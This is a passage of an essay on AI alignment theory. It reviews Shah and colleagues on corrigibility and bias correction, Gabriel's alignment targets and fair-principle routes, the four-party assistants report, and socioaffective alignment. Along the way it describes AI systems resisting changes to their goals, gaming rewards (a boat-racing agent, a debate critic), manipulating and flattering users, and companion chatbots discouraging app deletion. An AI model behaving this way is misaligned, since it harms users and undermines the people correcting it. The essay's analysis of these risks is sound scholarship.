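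Designers may also want to correct for bias, by which Shah and colleagues mean errors that people would reject on deeper reflection, such as preferring an answer because it is longer. Few would object to correcting that, but their list also includes risk aversion. A judge might consider the drought clauses without knowing whether she will turn out to be a householder or a farmer. Clause A gives her an average loss of about €50. Clause B lowers the average to about €40, but with a 1 in 2,501 chance of losing €100,000. She may choose A for the same reason that people buy insurance. If the designers correct her caution as a bias, her verdict changes to B.

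The list also includes egocentric bias, which leads raters to endorse answers that fit their own beliefs and worldviews. This is plainly a fault when the question is factual, but raters judge moral questions largely by their worldviews.

One proposed remedy is to learn a model of human biases and use it to estimate what raters would have said without those biases. This is uncomfortably close to the paper's own example of misalignment, the AI city planner that believed residents would agree with it "if they knew better". Debate is safer in this respect because it gives people reasons and lets them decide, whereas correcting for bias afterwards replaces their judgment with an estimate they may never see.

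Another value judgement concerns requests that could lead to harm. Shah and colleagues note that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as when a user asks how to make a bomb. A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, so most safeguards try to improve its ability to tell harmful requests from innocent ones. Better detection does not remove the need to choose. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask a certain chemistry question intends to hurt someone. Research can improve that estimate, but someone still has to decide whether helping the other 999 is worth the risk of one attack.

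### Corrigibility, check-ins and bounded autonomy

Shah and colleagues also suggest what the policy could contain, including corrigibility. In the narrow sense, a corrigible AI system cooperates when its developers or users try to correct it. In Christiano's wider sense, it also keeps them informed and in control. Shah and colleagues think corrigibility may not arise by default, because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. They would train for it by choosing suitable examples and rewards, for instance by rewarding the system for volunteering information its users would want. They hope the difference between real and faked corrigibility is sharp enough for a model to remain truly corrigible in new situations.

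As a simpler measure, an assistant can check in with the user by asking what they want before it starts, explaining its plan, and requesting approval before an expensive purchase. Under bounded autonomy, designers give the system well-defined tasks and limited resources, so that it works more like a tool than an independent agent. The authors argue that these limits need not make the system much less useful, since inventing a cure for a disease takes expertise but rarely full autonomy. They also think bounded autonomy helps preserve human agency, which might reduce some of the structural risks that they otherwise leave out.

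All of these measures increase control but reduce convenience. Frequent questions tire users, and as systems become more reliable, many people may prefer an assistant that acts without asking. How much control to keep therefore depends partly on what people should decide for themselves.

Corrigibility also requires a choice about who does the correcting. "Developers or users" is a clear answer only when the two agree. If the developer updates a booking assistant to favour cinemas that pay commission, and a user tells it to ignore the update, the assistant cannot accept both corrections.

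The best argument for corrigibility is that it suits people with very different values. Anyone who might have chosen the wrong policy should want to be able to change it later, and a corrigible system allows that. But it also gives the final say to whoever controls the system, including a developer with bad aims.

### Whether the methods can serve any target

Shah and colleagues suggest that regulators could set requirements for models, which assumes that alignment techniques can serve "arbitrary training targets". The mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues give this assumption some support. The researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but the judge rewarded correct ones, and the solver learned to produce them, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before.

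One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. But training rewarded it more for winning, so it became as quarrelsome as a critic told to attack. A written policy has little effect if the rewards conflict with it. The techniques train a model towards whatever the judge rewards, which matches the policy only as far as the judge can recognise what the policy requires. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two basic difficulties for oversight methods: finding a suitable target and verifying that a method comes close to it.

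Debate also suits some policies better than others. It relies on arguments, and Shah and colleagues concede that some good reasons have no short explanation in words. A debater can quote a ban on naming private individuals, but has no such rule to quote when the policy requires tact with the bereaved. A judge who senses that a reply is cold may then lose confidence when a fluent debater defends it. Gabriel has argued more generally that training methods can favour some moral theories over others.

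Corrigibility rules out some training targets. A developer could not train a model both to accept the developer's corrections and to do what is morally right even when the developer tries to stop it. Many people would gladly give up the second goal, at least for now, but that would be a moral choice about who should make the final decision.

The claim holds best for targets that judges can recognise, that debaters can argue about and that leave room for correction. A legislature that required assistants to treat political opponents fairly could use these methods if judges largely agreed on which answers were unfair. If the judges split along party lines, the developer would need a rule for combining their verdicts before training the model.

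## Iason Gabriel's account of what AI should be aligned with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked how to choose the values AI should follow, and who has the right to choose them, when people disagree about what is good. A legislature that wants assistants to treat political opponents fairly, for example, has already made such a choice.

Gabriel distinguishes two ambitions for alignment. Minimalists want to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while maximalists want it to follow the best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. The programme of Shah and colleagues is close to the minimalist ambition because it focuses on severe harm. Gabriel agrees with minimalists that a system that optimises for almost any single measure could harm people, but he adds that a safe and reliable system could still be far from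 what people truly want.

### One request and six targets

Suppose a mother tells her assistant, "Get my daughter into the best school in town." The school has more applicants than places and gives priority to families who live nearby. This example, which is not Gabriel's, shows how the six targets he considers differ.

If the assistant follows her **instructions**, it does what she literally says. It might take "best" to mean the highest exam results and choose a school that gets them by pushing out struggling pupils like her daughter. Gabriel compares this problem to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He also cites an AI system that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

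This objection now applies somewhat less to ordinary conversation. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an opinion piece on an online forum, claims that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean. A current assistant would probably ask the mother what she is looking for in a school. But literalism remains a problem in the scores that developers use for training. For example, the critic in the mathematics debates learned to win by writing longer objections.

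An assistant aligned with her **expressed intentions** would look for a school where her daughter would do well. This requires a good grasp of language, culture and institutions, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on it. But a system that acts very quickly will face choices its user has formed no intention about. Intentions can also be mistaken or morally wrong. If the mother intends the assistant to give her brother's address, which is closer to the school, an assistant that follows her intention will put a false address on the form.

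The assistant could instead work out her **revealed preferences** from her behaviour. This would let it act without waiting for instructions, and economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. If she has visited only the schools on one bus route, she may want a short journey, dislike driving, or not know about other schools. Her everyday choices also reveal little about what she would want in an emergency.

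Gabriel's deeper objection is that how people behave does not obviously settle what an AI system ought to do. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt their preferences to what they expect to get, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A mother who grew up poor may never look at the most selective school because she assumes it does not take families like hers, and an assistant that learned from her searches would then never suggest it.

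**Informed preferences** are what she would want if she were rational and well informed. Aligning AI with them would correct her mistake about the selective school, but someone would have to decide how to correct her actual preferences, which is the power the AI city planner abused. More information also might not remove unethical wishes. Gabriel cites David Hume for the view that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal. The mother could know everything about the admissions rules and the other applicants and still want to use her brother's address. Some philosophers think rationality also rules out some goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals it requires.

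Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, object that Gabriel is too quick to dismiss idealised preferences. The strength of this objection depends on how much idealising changes the person. If the ideal version of the mother merely has more facts and better logic, Hume's point still applies. If she also cares equally about other people's children, she will give up the false address. But she will do so because someone built a moral standard into the ideal, which makes idealised preferences hard to tell apart from the last target on Gabriel's list.

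An assistant could also serve her **interests**, meaning what is objectively good for her, such as health, security, education, friendship and autonomy. People disagree less about these goods than about what is rational. Such an assistant would not help her to harm herself, and Gabriel regards avoiding harm to human interests, alongside safety, as a rough condition for acceptable AI. But people are not entitled to everything that is in their interest. If nobody finds out, the false address may be very good for this family but bad for a child who lives around the corner from the school. An account of interests does not by itself explain how to weigh one child against the other, or whether future people and animals count.

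Gabriel's last target is **values**, where the AI "does what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". On most views of what it ought to do, the assistant would help with school visits, the application and any appeal, but would not lie about the address. Gabriel prefers this target partly because moral principles can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed it would carry out its user's intentions within limits set by other people's interests. Gabriel does not think this target requires objective moral truths, because in practice developers could only align AI with people's beliefs about value. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar view of the earlier targets, treating preferences as evidence about how AI should behave but not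 as the final standard.

The phrase "the individual or society" leaves a lot undecided. The mother may believe that parents should do whatever it takes for their children, while most of the town thinks she should not cheat. Even if everyone in town agreed about parents, they might apply a different standard to machines. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) draws on studies showing that people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike. The neighbours might forgive a desperate mother for the lie but not forgive the assistant. Gabriel's preferred target therefore leaves open which principles AI should follow and who should select them.

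### Why the technical and normative questions are connected

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the hope among some researchers that they can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people choose later. He thinks the methods developers use may make some values easier to build in than others.

His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Act utilitarianism has the same structure, since it tells people to choose whichever action will produce the most happiness. Gabriel therefore expects reinforcement learning to suit utilitarianism better than theories that do not tell people to maximise anything. Some of these theories ask only that everyone have enough, and others give individuals rights that nobody may violate for a greater total good. Kantian and contractualist theories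 require an agent to examine its reasons and ask, for instance, whether everyone could act on them. Gabriel thought this was well beyond most AI systems in 2020.

Rights are awkward for a system that maximises reward. Suppose training gives the assistant 10 points for winning a school place, and a false address raises the chance of success from 20% to 90%. Lying then gains 7 points on average. If each lie carries a penalty of 5 points, the assistant still gains 2 points and learns to lie. A penalty of 8 points stops it, but if the developer later doubles the reward for a place, the lie gains 14 points and the assistant starts lying again. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas someone who believes in a strict duty of honesty thinks that no gain justifies the lie.

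Developers can also use methods that treat a rule as a fixed limit on what the system may do. Gabriel notes that the most promising of these methods require developers to specify the limit completely in advance, and that the trained system tends to respect it only approximately.

Another option is to have the system learn from examples instead of written principles. It might imitate a person of good character, which would fit virtue ethics, the tradition that judges actions by the character they express. Developers would then need to identify a moral expert. Or the system might infer people's values from large records of their behaviour, in which case developers must decide whose behaviour to include. Gabriel asks, for instance, whether the data should cover sociopaths. He adds that facts about what people do cannot settle what they ought to do, since the people in the data may be wrong.

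Developers have since found a way to train models on principles written in ordinary language. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* describes constitutional AI as using a "teacher" model to check answers against a written list. One early instruction, reproduced in *Constitutional AI Alignment*, called for responses that were "wise, peaceful, and ethical". These words describe good character, and developers did not have to turn them into a formula. They could just as easily write a rule that the model must never deceive a third party on its user's behalf. This part of Gabriel's argument is out of date because he was writing about systems that could not interpret such a sentence.

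The rest of Gabriel's account has held up better. The model still learns to do whatever its judge rewards, so a rule against deception will work only if the judge notices the deception and gives it more weight than a helpful result. Written principles also conflict. Suppose the assistant discovers that another family has used a false address. Telling the school may be fairer but may also violate that family's privacy.

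Such conflicts are common in the data that developers use. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of human comparisons between answers, the principles either conflict or favour neither answer. The people comparing the answers then have to use their own judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) proposes ways to measure this discretion, applies them to two existing datasets, and concludes that current methods allow too much discretion with too little scrutiny. According to *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, models lack a robust ability to recognise and resolve conflicts between norms, and attackers can exploit this.

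The simple thesis is therefore more plausible than it was in 2020 if it means only that developers can write down any principles they like. It is much less plausible as a claim about behaviour, because training also determines which principle gives way when two conflict. Gabriel thought the thesis might express a good goal, AI that is compatible with many sets of values, but he warned that developers would have to pursue it deliberately. Otherwise they may favour one moral outlook out of habit. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues that this has happened in research on algorithmic fairness, where a utilitarian approach dominates, and proposes a Kantian alternative.

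### Reasonable pluralism

One way to end the argument about the mother and her neighbours would be to discover the true moral theory and train AI to follow it, but Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory contains the whole truth. The major Western theories either have implications that most people find plainly wrong or leave too many cases undecided.

His main argument would still apply if someone did find the true moral theory. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Whoever found the true theory probably could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone. Building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably reject it, which Gabriel thinks could become a form of domination.

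Gabriel argues that the problem remains even if a philosopher weights several moral theories by how likely she thinks each is to be correct, because other reasonable people would weight them differently.

He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI that doesn't require people to agree about morality as a whole. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both accept, for different reasons, that an assistant should not lie to a school. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

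However, fairness is itself a value, and people can disagree about which procedures are fair. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's interview with Gabriel, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), raises this difficulty. His approach assumes that people are free and equal, and someone who thinks religious authorities should decide moral questions for everyone would reject that assumption. A defender of Gabriel can reply that there is no neutral alternative. If nobody sets up a procedure, the developer chooses the principles, which is also a procedure, and one that people who disagree with the developer have less reason to accept.

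### Three routes to fair principles

The first route is to look for principles that people already share. An AI system could follow the ideas of justice its own society endorses, but Gabriel looks further because some societies support oppressive practices, groups with decent but different moralities come into conflict, and AI may be hard to divide up by country. He turns to human rights, which people around the world support on religious, contractual and practical grounds.

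The most widely accepted human rights give AI the least guidance. Most people agree that nobody should suffer violence, but this rules out few of the things an assistant might do. Rights to goods such as education would give AI more to aim for, but they have less support in practice. Even a universally accepted right to schooling would only require a school for every child, without determining who gets the last place at the best one. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so someone would have to work out what they require of an AI system.

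Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these principles mean and how to apply them. Companies had written more of the codes than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

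Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if nobody could shape the rules to favour themselves. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. A parent behind the veil would not know whether her family lived next to the school or across town, or whether she had a brother whose address could help her get a place there, so she would have little reason to want assistants that help some families cheat.

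Gabriel expects people behind the veil of ignorance to want AI that is safe and avoids actions that benefit no one. More tentatively, he thinks they would want humans to keep opportunities to control AI, because they would value their own freedom. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this principle would require AI to benefit the worst-off people as much as possible.

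The main difficulty is that people behind the veil need to know what the AI will be used for. It might be a personal assistant, a commercial service, or part of a public system such as healthcare, and Gabriel thinks people would choose different principles for each. Another limitation is that he only predicts what people would choose, although researchers at DeepMind have since tested actual choices in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*.

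The remaining route is social choice, which means combining people's actual views by a vote or some other rule. Here the difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose the town wants a principle for allocating school places, and three equally large groups rank the options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the school | Distance | Lottery | Exam |
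| Families across town | Lottery | Exam | Distance |
| Parents of high scorers | Exam | Distance | Lottery |

Two of the three groups prefer distance to a lottery, two prefer a lottery to an exam, and two prefer an exam to distance. Whichever option the town adopts, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the twentieth that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a few conditions that each seem mild. Gabriel adds that such rules cannot determine who gets a vote or how to measure the strength of people's views.

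Gabriel is more hopeful about a democratic version, in which people discuss proposals and then vote on general principles. A vote shows that people have actually endorsed a principle, which gives it a legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot. But someone still has to decide where the vote takes place and whether individuals or states take part, and the paradoxes can return at that stage. Following Sen, he argues that no method is perfect and that people have to design one that is good enough.

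Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether democratic choice is really better than leaving the principles to experts. They think the most promising argument is that expert choice would illegitimately coerce people. To make it work, democrats would have to show that:

- the way developers align an AI system can really coerce its users;
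- coercion of this kind would be illegitimate;
- democratic approaches can provide a justification that removes the illegitimacy;
- expert approaches cannot prevent it.

The first step is doubtful for the mother's assistant, because she can fill in the form herself if it refuses to enter the false address. The step is much easier to establish for an AI system that runs admissions for the whole town, because families cannot avoid that system. The case for democratic choice therefore probably grows stronger as people lose the option of going elsewhere, which fits Gabriel's view that legitimacy may matter less for weaker forms of AI.

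Gabriel thinks the routes could work together. However they are combined, he wants a process that includes everyone willing to cooperate, gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, and produces detailed guidance that lasts. He also wants the process to account for the possibility of widespread moral error. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and present ones may be doing the same, so he thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to today's morality. This is hard to combine with lasting guidance, and he does not explain how to balance the two.

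### From intentions to the fair treatment of claims

The six targets mostly concern one person and one AI system. In later work, Gabriel paid more attention to the other people a system affects. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) called for serious thought about "social value alignment". In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argued that AI used in contexts where norms of justice apply must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which he wrote with many colleagues, relates alignment to four parties, including the developer and society.

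In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) turned this concern into an argument against two popular accounts of alignment, one on which AI should follow human intentions and another on which it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Geoff Keeling is a philosopher affiliated with Google, according to PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling*.

Their first criticism is that both accounts are incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance to an AI system that works in many settings and affects many people. In the school request, for example, intent alignment does not settle what the assistant owes the other families. Honesty rules out the false address, but it is less clear what helpfulness and harmlessness require. Even an honest application, if it succeeds, takes a place that another child would have had. If this counts as harm, the assistant can hardly help anyone apply to a popular school.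 If it does not, some principle must distinguish fair competition from harm, and "helpful, honest and harmless" does not include one.

Gabriel and Keeling also think that supporters of these accounts give the wrong kind of justification for them. In their view, people affected by an AI system are owed a justification they could accept despite having different values. If the family that lost its place asked why the assistant lied, the developer could truthfully answer that it did what its user intended, but this would give the family no reason to accept the result. If the assistant had instead followed a principle that came from a process in which the family's claims counted equally, the developer could at least offer a justification addressed to them.

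Gabriel and Keeling therefore propose that AI should be aligned with principles that result from fair processes. They argue that this meets the standard of public justification, makes sense of people's intuitions about AI, and exposes kinds of misalignment that others have overlooked. On their view, an assistant that obeys its user perfectly could still be misaligned if it treats a third party unfairly. This definition of misalignment is much wider than the safety paper's, which depends on the developer's intent. They also claim that fair processes can generate a complete set of principles that vary with context. At an Oxford seminar in January 2025, Gabriel claimed only a "fuller" set, which is easier to defend because even a very good process will leave some cases undecided.

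A fair process still has to deal with claims of different strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two children want the last school place, and one has a claim 1.5 times as strong as the other's. A system that always favours the stronger claim gives the child with the weaker claim no chance, while a lottery weighted by strength gives her a 40% chance. The lottery matters more if every school uses the same system, because a child with a slightly weaker claim would otherwise lose everywhere.

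### Objections to the search for fair principles

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that current training methods can deliver what fairness requires. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, they concluded that neither crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, nor constitutional AI gives controversial answers sufficient justification or political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. Gabriel and Keeling could accept much of this, since on their view a list of principles is only as legitimate as the process that produced it, but their own proposal then depends on processes that still have to be built.

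In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) make the more radical criticism that the ethics of alignment, by focusing on control, weakens people's ability to make substantive ethical judgements and political decisions about how to live with AI. For example, a town might debate how its admissions system should rank children without ever asking whether it wants an AI system to rank them at all. Gabriel's 2020 paper contains a partial reply. He ends it by denying that any particular form of AI is inevitable and calling on technologists to consider what they want to build and why. But his three routes are ways to select principles for systems that someone has already decided to build.

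Scholars also disagree about whether a fair agreement can be imagined rather than actually reached. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss a proposal called resource-rational contractualism and suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could help to identify principles and guide an AI system's moral reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a related proposal in which a model anticipates the objections of the people it affects. It contrasts this with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that actual discussion with those people is needed, and reports that simulations by current language models still fall short on contested ethical questions.

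The two approaches are compatible. An assistant cannot consult every family in town before it fills in a form, so it must anticipate some of their objections. The town can still hold a meeting about the principles the assistant applies, where parents may raise objections that no model predicted.

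## The 2024 report on AI assistants and its four parties

An assistant that fills in a school application acts for one family, but the other families in town and the company that built the assistant also have a stake in what it does. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which Gabriel and his colleague Arianna Manzini announced on 19 April 2024, includes all of them in its account of alignment. Most of its 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google, and four of them later helped write the safety paper.

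The assistants report is more than 200 pages long and covers AI agents that people can instruct in ordinary language and that plan and carry out a series of actions for them. It starts with the technology, then covers safety and malicious use, the assistant's effects on its user, and its effects on society, including misinformation, the economy and the environment. Few such assistants existed at the time, but the authors tried to anticipate their effects because they thought it would probably be too late to change course once those effects were certain. They admit that a group of experts working this way will have blind spots, and that many of their conjectures still need to be tested by experiment.

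### Who can gain at whose expense

Gabriel and Keeling wrote the chapter on value alignment. They consider an assistant aligned with its user when it benefits her, at her request and in the way she expects. The last two conditions protect her autonomy, since an assistant that improved her life unasked might leave her dependent on it and no longer in charge. But an assistant that serves its user well can still harm other people, so they want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". They describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. The developer may be a company, a state or a loose network of individuals, and society includes people who never use the assistant.

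On this view, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another. The chapter lists six ways this can happen, with a brief illustration of each. A single request can show all six. In a 2025 *Nature* comment, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues imagine a user who tells her assistant to get her a better mobile phone contract. The assistant compares the offers, authorises the switch and cancels the old contract.

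If training rewards the assistant whenever a customer agrees to switch networks, the assistant may learn to exaggerate the faults of her current network until she agrees. It then achieves its goal at the user's expense, and also at society's expense if she repeats the false claims and they spread.

The user may be the one who gains. She might have the assistant open 50 accounts under invented names to collect introductory discounts, which other customers end up paying for.

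The developer gains at her expense if it takes a secret commission from one network and has the assistant recommend that network's contract even though it is more expensive. It gains at society's expense if it uses the assistant to send the telecoms regulator thousands of letters from invented customers opposing a rule that would cost the company money.

An assistant can also favor society too much over the other parties. For example, a government might cite national security and require the assistant to report everyone who asks for a prepaid phone.

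Gabriel and Keeling add two cases in which nobody gains. The assistant might cancel the old contract a week before the new one starts, leaving the user without a phone. Or it might misunderstand speakers of a regional dialect and find them worse deals, which is unfair to them and benefits no one.

The report leaves out cases in which the user gains at the developer's expense. An assistant with strong privacy settings might deprive its developer of data needed to make money, but the report counts it as aligned, just not commercially viable. The report also sees no moral problem if a user frustrates the assistant's own goals, because it assumes that assistants of this kind have no moral standing.

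Much depends on the word "disproportionately". A company has to earn something, and few people would object to an openly stated fee of €5 for finding a contract. A hidden commission that raises the bill by €8 a month costs the user €192 over two years, and most people would call that a betrayal. Intuition is enough to judge both cases, but not a €40 fee that the company mentions only in its terms of service. For harder cases, Gabriel and Keeling rely on principles from a fair process, so a developer can learn from their account whose claims to check but not how much each party is owed.

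Even a fair process might not settle every conflict by weighing one person's interests against another's. Suppose the user asks whether her neighbour can afford the same contract, and the assistant has access to his messages, which show that he is in debt. An honest answer would help her but reveal his debt. Gabriel and Keeling doubt that the assistant should weigh her benefit against his embarrassment, because people usually think of privacy as a right. They raise this objection to the view that an assistant need only be helpful, honest and harmless, though they consider that formula a good start for chatbots.

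"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" predicts that misalignment will be common unless developers work to prevent it. Companies can win customers by pleasing them without doing them much good, and they profit from users who find it hard to leave. Harm to non-users is easy to ignore when it is spread thinly over many people.

### The same cases under the safety paper's definitions

The safety paper focuses on severe harm, but Shah and colleagues state that their four risk areas apply to harm from AI in general, so it is fair to test the definitions on a phone contract.

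| Case | Classification in the safety paper |
|---|---|
| The AI system gains at the user's expense (exaggerated faults) | Misalignment, if the developer did not intend the manipulation |
| The AI system gains at society's expense (false claims that spread) | Misalignment, on the same condition |
| The user gains at society's expense (50 false accounts) | Misuse, if the developer did not want the fraud |
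| The developer gains at the user's expense (secret commission) | Neither misuse nor misalignment, because the developer intends it |
| The developer gains at society's expense (letters to the regulator) | Neither, for the same reason |
| Society gains at the user's expense (reports on prepaid phones) | Neither, if the developer builds in the reporting on purpose |
| The user suffers and nobody gains (a week without a phone) | A mistake, if the system had no way to know about the gap |
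| Society suffers and nobody gains (worse deals for dialect speakers) | Misalignment, if the bias comes from training and the designers would reject it |

In the safety paper, Shah and colleagues reserve the category of structural risk for harms that no human or AI system intends and that no single person could have prevented by acting differently. Cases in which the developer gains can fall outside this category, even though they name incentives among the main causes of structural risks. For example, a company that takes a secret commission intends its customer to overpay, and a single executive could stop the practice.

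The structural risk category fits better when companies cause harm without intending to. If three developers each find that talkative assistants attract customers, one that makes its assistant less talkative will lose users to the other two. None of them wants people to neglect their friends, but none can prevent it alone. The safety paper lists AI companions that distract people from real relationships as a structural risk, citing the assistants report. A monopolist with the same talkative assistant would not fit the definition, because it could solve the problem by itself.

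The safety paper's more precise definition of misalignment refers to reasons for harm that the designers "would not endorse", so it applies even when a company has not looked closely at its own product. Suppose a reward for long conversations has taught an assistant to flatter lonely users, and the designers would be dismayed to find out. By this definition, the assistant is misaligned. If the designers find out and keep the reward because it is profitable, they have endorsed the reason, and the same flattery no longer counts as misalignment.

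The safety paper uses the phrase "designer/user" once, in its discussion of oversight. That wording would cover the secret commission again, because the customer would not endorse it. It would still leave out harms that suit both the company and its customer. For example, an assistant might get its users cheap contracts by tying up every network's helpline with automated calls, so that nobody else can get through.

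The best defense of the safety paper is that a developer's bad intent is a problem for law and governance, and alignment techniques cannot solve it. Better techniques would only make a dishonest developer's assistant more reliably dishonest, and a technical safeguard cannot restrain a company that is free to remove it. Courts, regulators and outside auditors can restrain the company, whether it is hiding a commission or trying to seize power.

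At least one company has already been held legally responsible for what its AI system did. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* recounts how an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022, and how a tribunal held the airline to the offer in February 2024. That case concerned an error, and the customer knew what the chatbot had promised him, but a customer who pays a hidden commission may never learn that she has grounds for complaint.

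The reply is right about bad intent, and that is a good reason for the safety paper not to offer a technical fix for it. The reply is less helpful to a company that means well. No law limits how attached a user may become to an assistant, so the company has to decide for itself whether to reward long conversations. Checking that the assistant follows the company's intentions won't settle this, because those intentions are in doubt. Asking who gains and who loses at least directs attention to the right people. DeepMind already uses the four-party framework internally, according to Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile of Gabriel.

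### Manipulation, dependence and companionship

An assistant that knows its user well can influence her in ways a search engine cannot. The 2024 report distinguishes persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation, and examines when each is permissible. It pays special attention to human-like features, such as a voice or a personality, which can make an assistant pleasant to use but can also encourage people to reveal private information and rely on it too much.

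The report's discussion of relationships starts from the values that make a relationship between people appropriate, which it lists as benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. It uses these values to identify four risks. An assistant might cause direct emotional or physical harm, for example by encouraging someone in a crisis to hurt himself. It might limit a user's development, as when a shy teenager practises conversation only with a companion that never disagrees. Its developer might exploit emotional dependence by charging more once the user is attached. And a user who relies on the assistant for her finances, diary and correspondence may be unable to manage if the service closes, even if she feels nothing for it.

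The report separates trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment, and trust in the assistant from trust in its developer. A user may be right to trust that an assistant can find the cheapest contract but wrong to trust that the assistant or its developer will act in her interest.

A developer who wants to protect users also needs a way to tell how they are doing. The report sets out three philosophical theories of well-being and does not choose among them. Suppose a man enjoys talking to his assistant for four hours every evening. If well-being consists of pleasure, he is doing well. If it consists of getting what one wants, the answer depends on whether to count tonight's wish for company or his wish for more friends. If some things, such as close relationships, are good for people whatever they feel about them, he is probably doing badly. The report recommends that developers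 be open about which assumptions they build in, and takes no position on whether assistants should raise users' well-being or merely avoid lowering it.

Well-being is also hard to measure. Answers to questionnaires depend on how people in different cultures understand the questions. Income and education are easier to record but may be poor indicators of whether someone's life is going well. Most existing measures show only correlations. If heavy users of an assistant are lonelier than other people, the assistant may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out.

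### Socioaffective alignment and social reward hacking

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) turned these concerns into an argument about alignment itself. First author Hannah Rose Kirk worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute. Training on people's feedback usually assumes that their wishes are stable and not caused by the system. But in a long relationship, the assistant can change both the wishes it is supposed to satisfy and how the user judges what she gets.

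In a hypothetical example of the problem, a companion app asks users to score its replies out of 5. A new user gives frank advice a 4 and flattery a 3. After months with a flattering model, she gives flattery a 5 and frank advice a 2. A developer who trusts her scores will conclude that the flattering model is better aligned than a frank one ever was, even though the flattering model helped create the preferences it now meets.

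Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account. Kirk and colleagues think that people are prone to such relationships because they respond socially to anything that gives social cues and seems to speak on its own behalf. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Although his secretary had watched him build it, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

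An exchange feels like a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is replaceable, and past conversations influence later ones. An assistant that remembers its user and acts on her behalf strengthens all three features. Kirk and colleagues consider it largely irrelevant whether the AI feels anything, because the user's belief that she is in a relationship is enough to change her behaviour.

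They call the main danger "social reward hacking". Ordinary reward hacking is a kind of specification gaming, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI system uses social and emotional cues to change what users want or believe, earning a short-term reward in a way that harms their long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, higher ratings or more personal information. Huxiu reports that this work on flattery has influenced how Google trains Gemini.

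There is good evidence that people form strong attachments to AI companions. Character.AI, which hosts them, reported in 2024 that it received 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. A 2023 report found that its users stayed about four times as long per visit as ChatGPT's. Users described heartbreak when companion apps changed their policies on sexual content, and some grieved when a service closed. Replika's chief executive has said of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?" The company's chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

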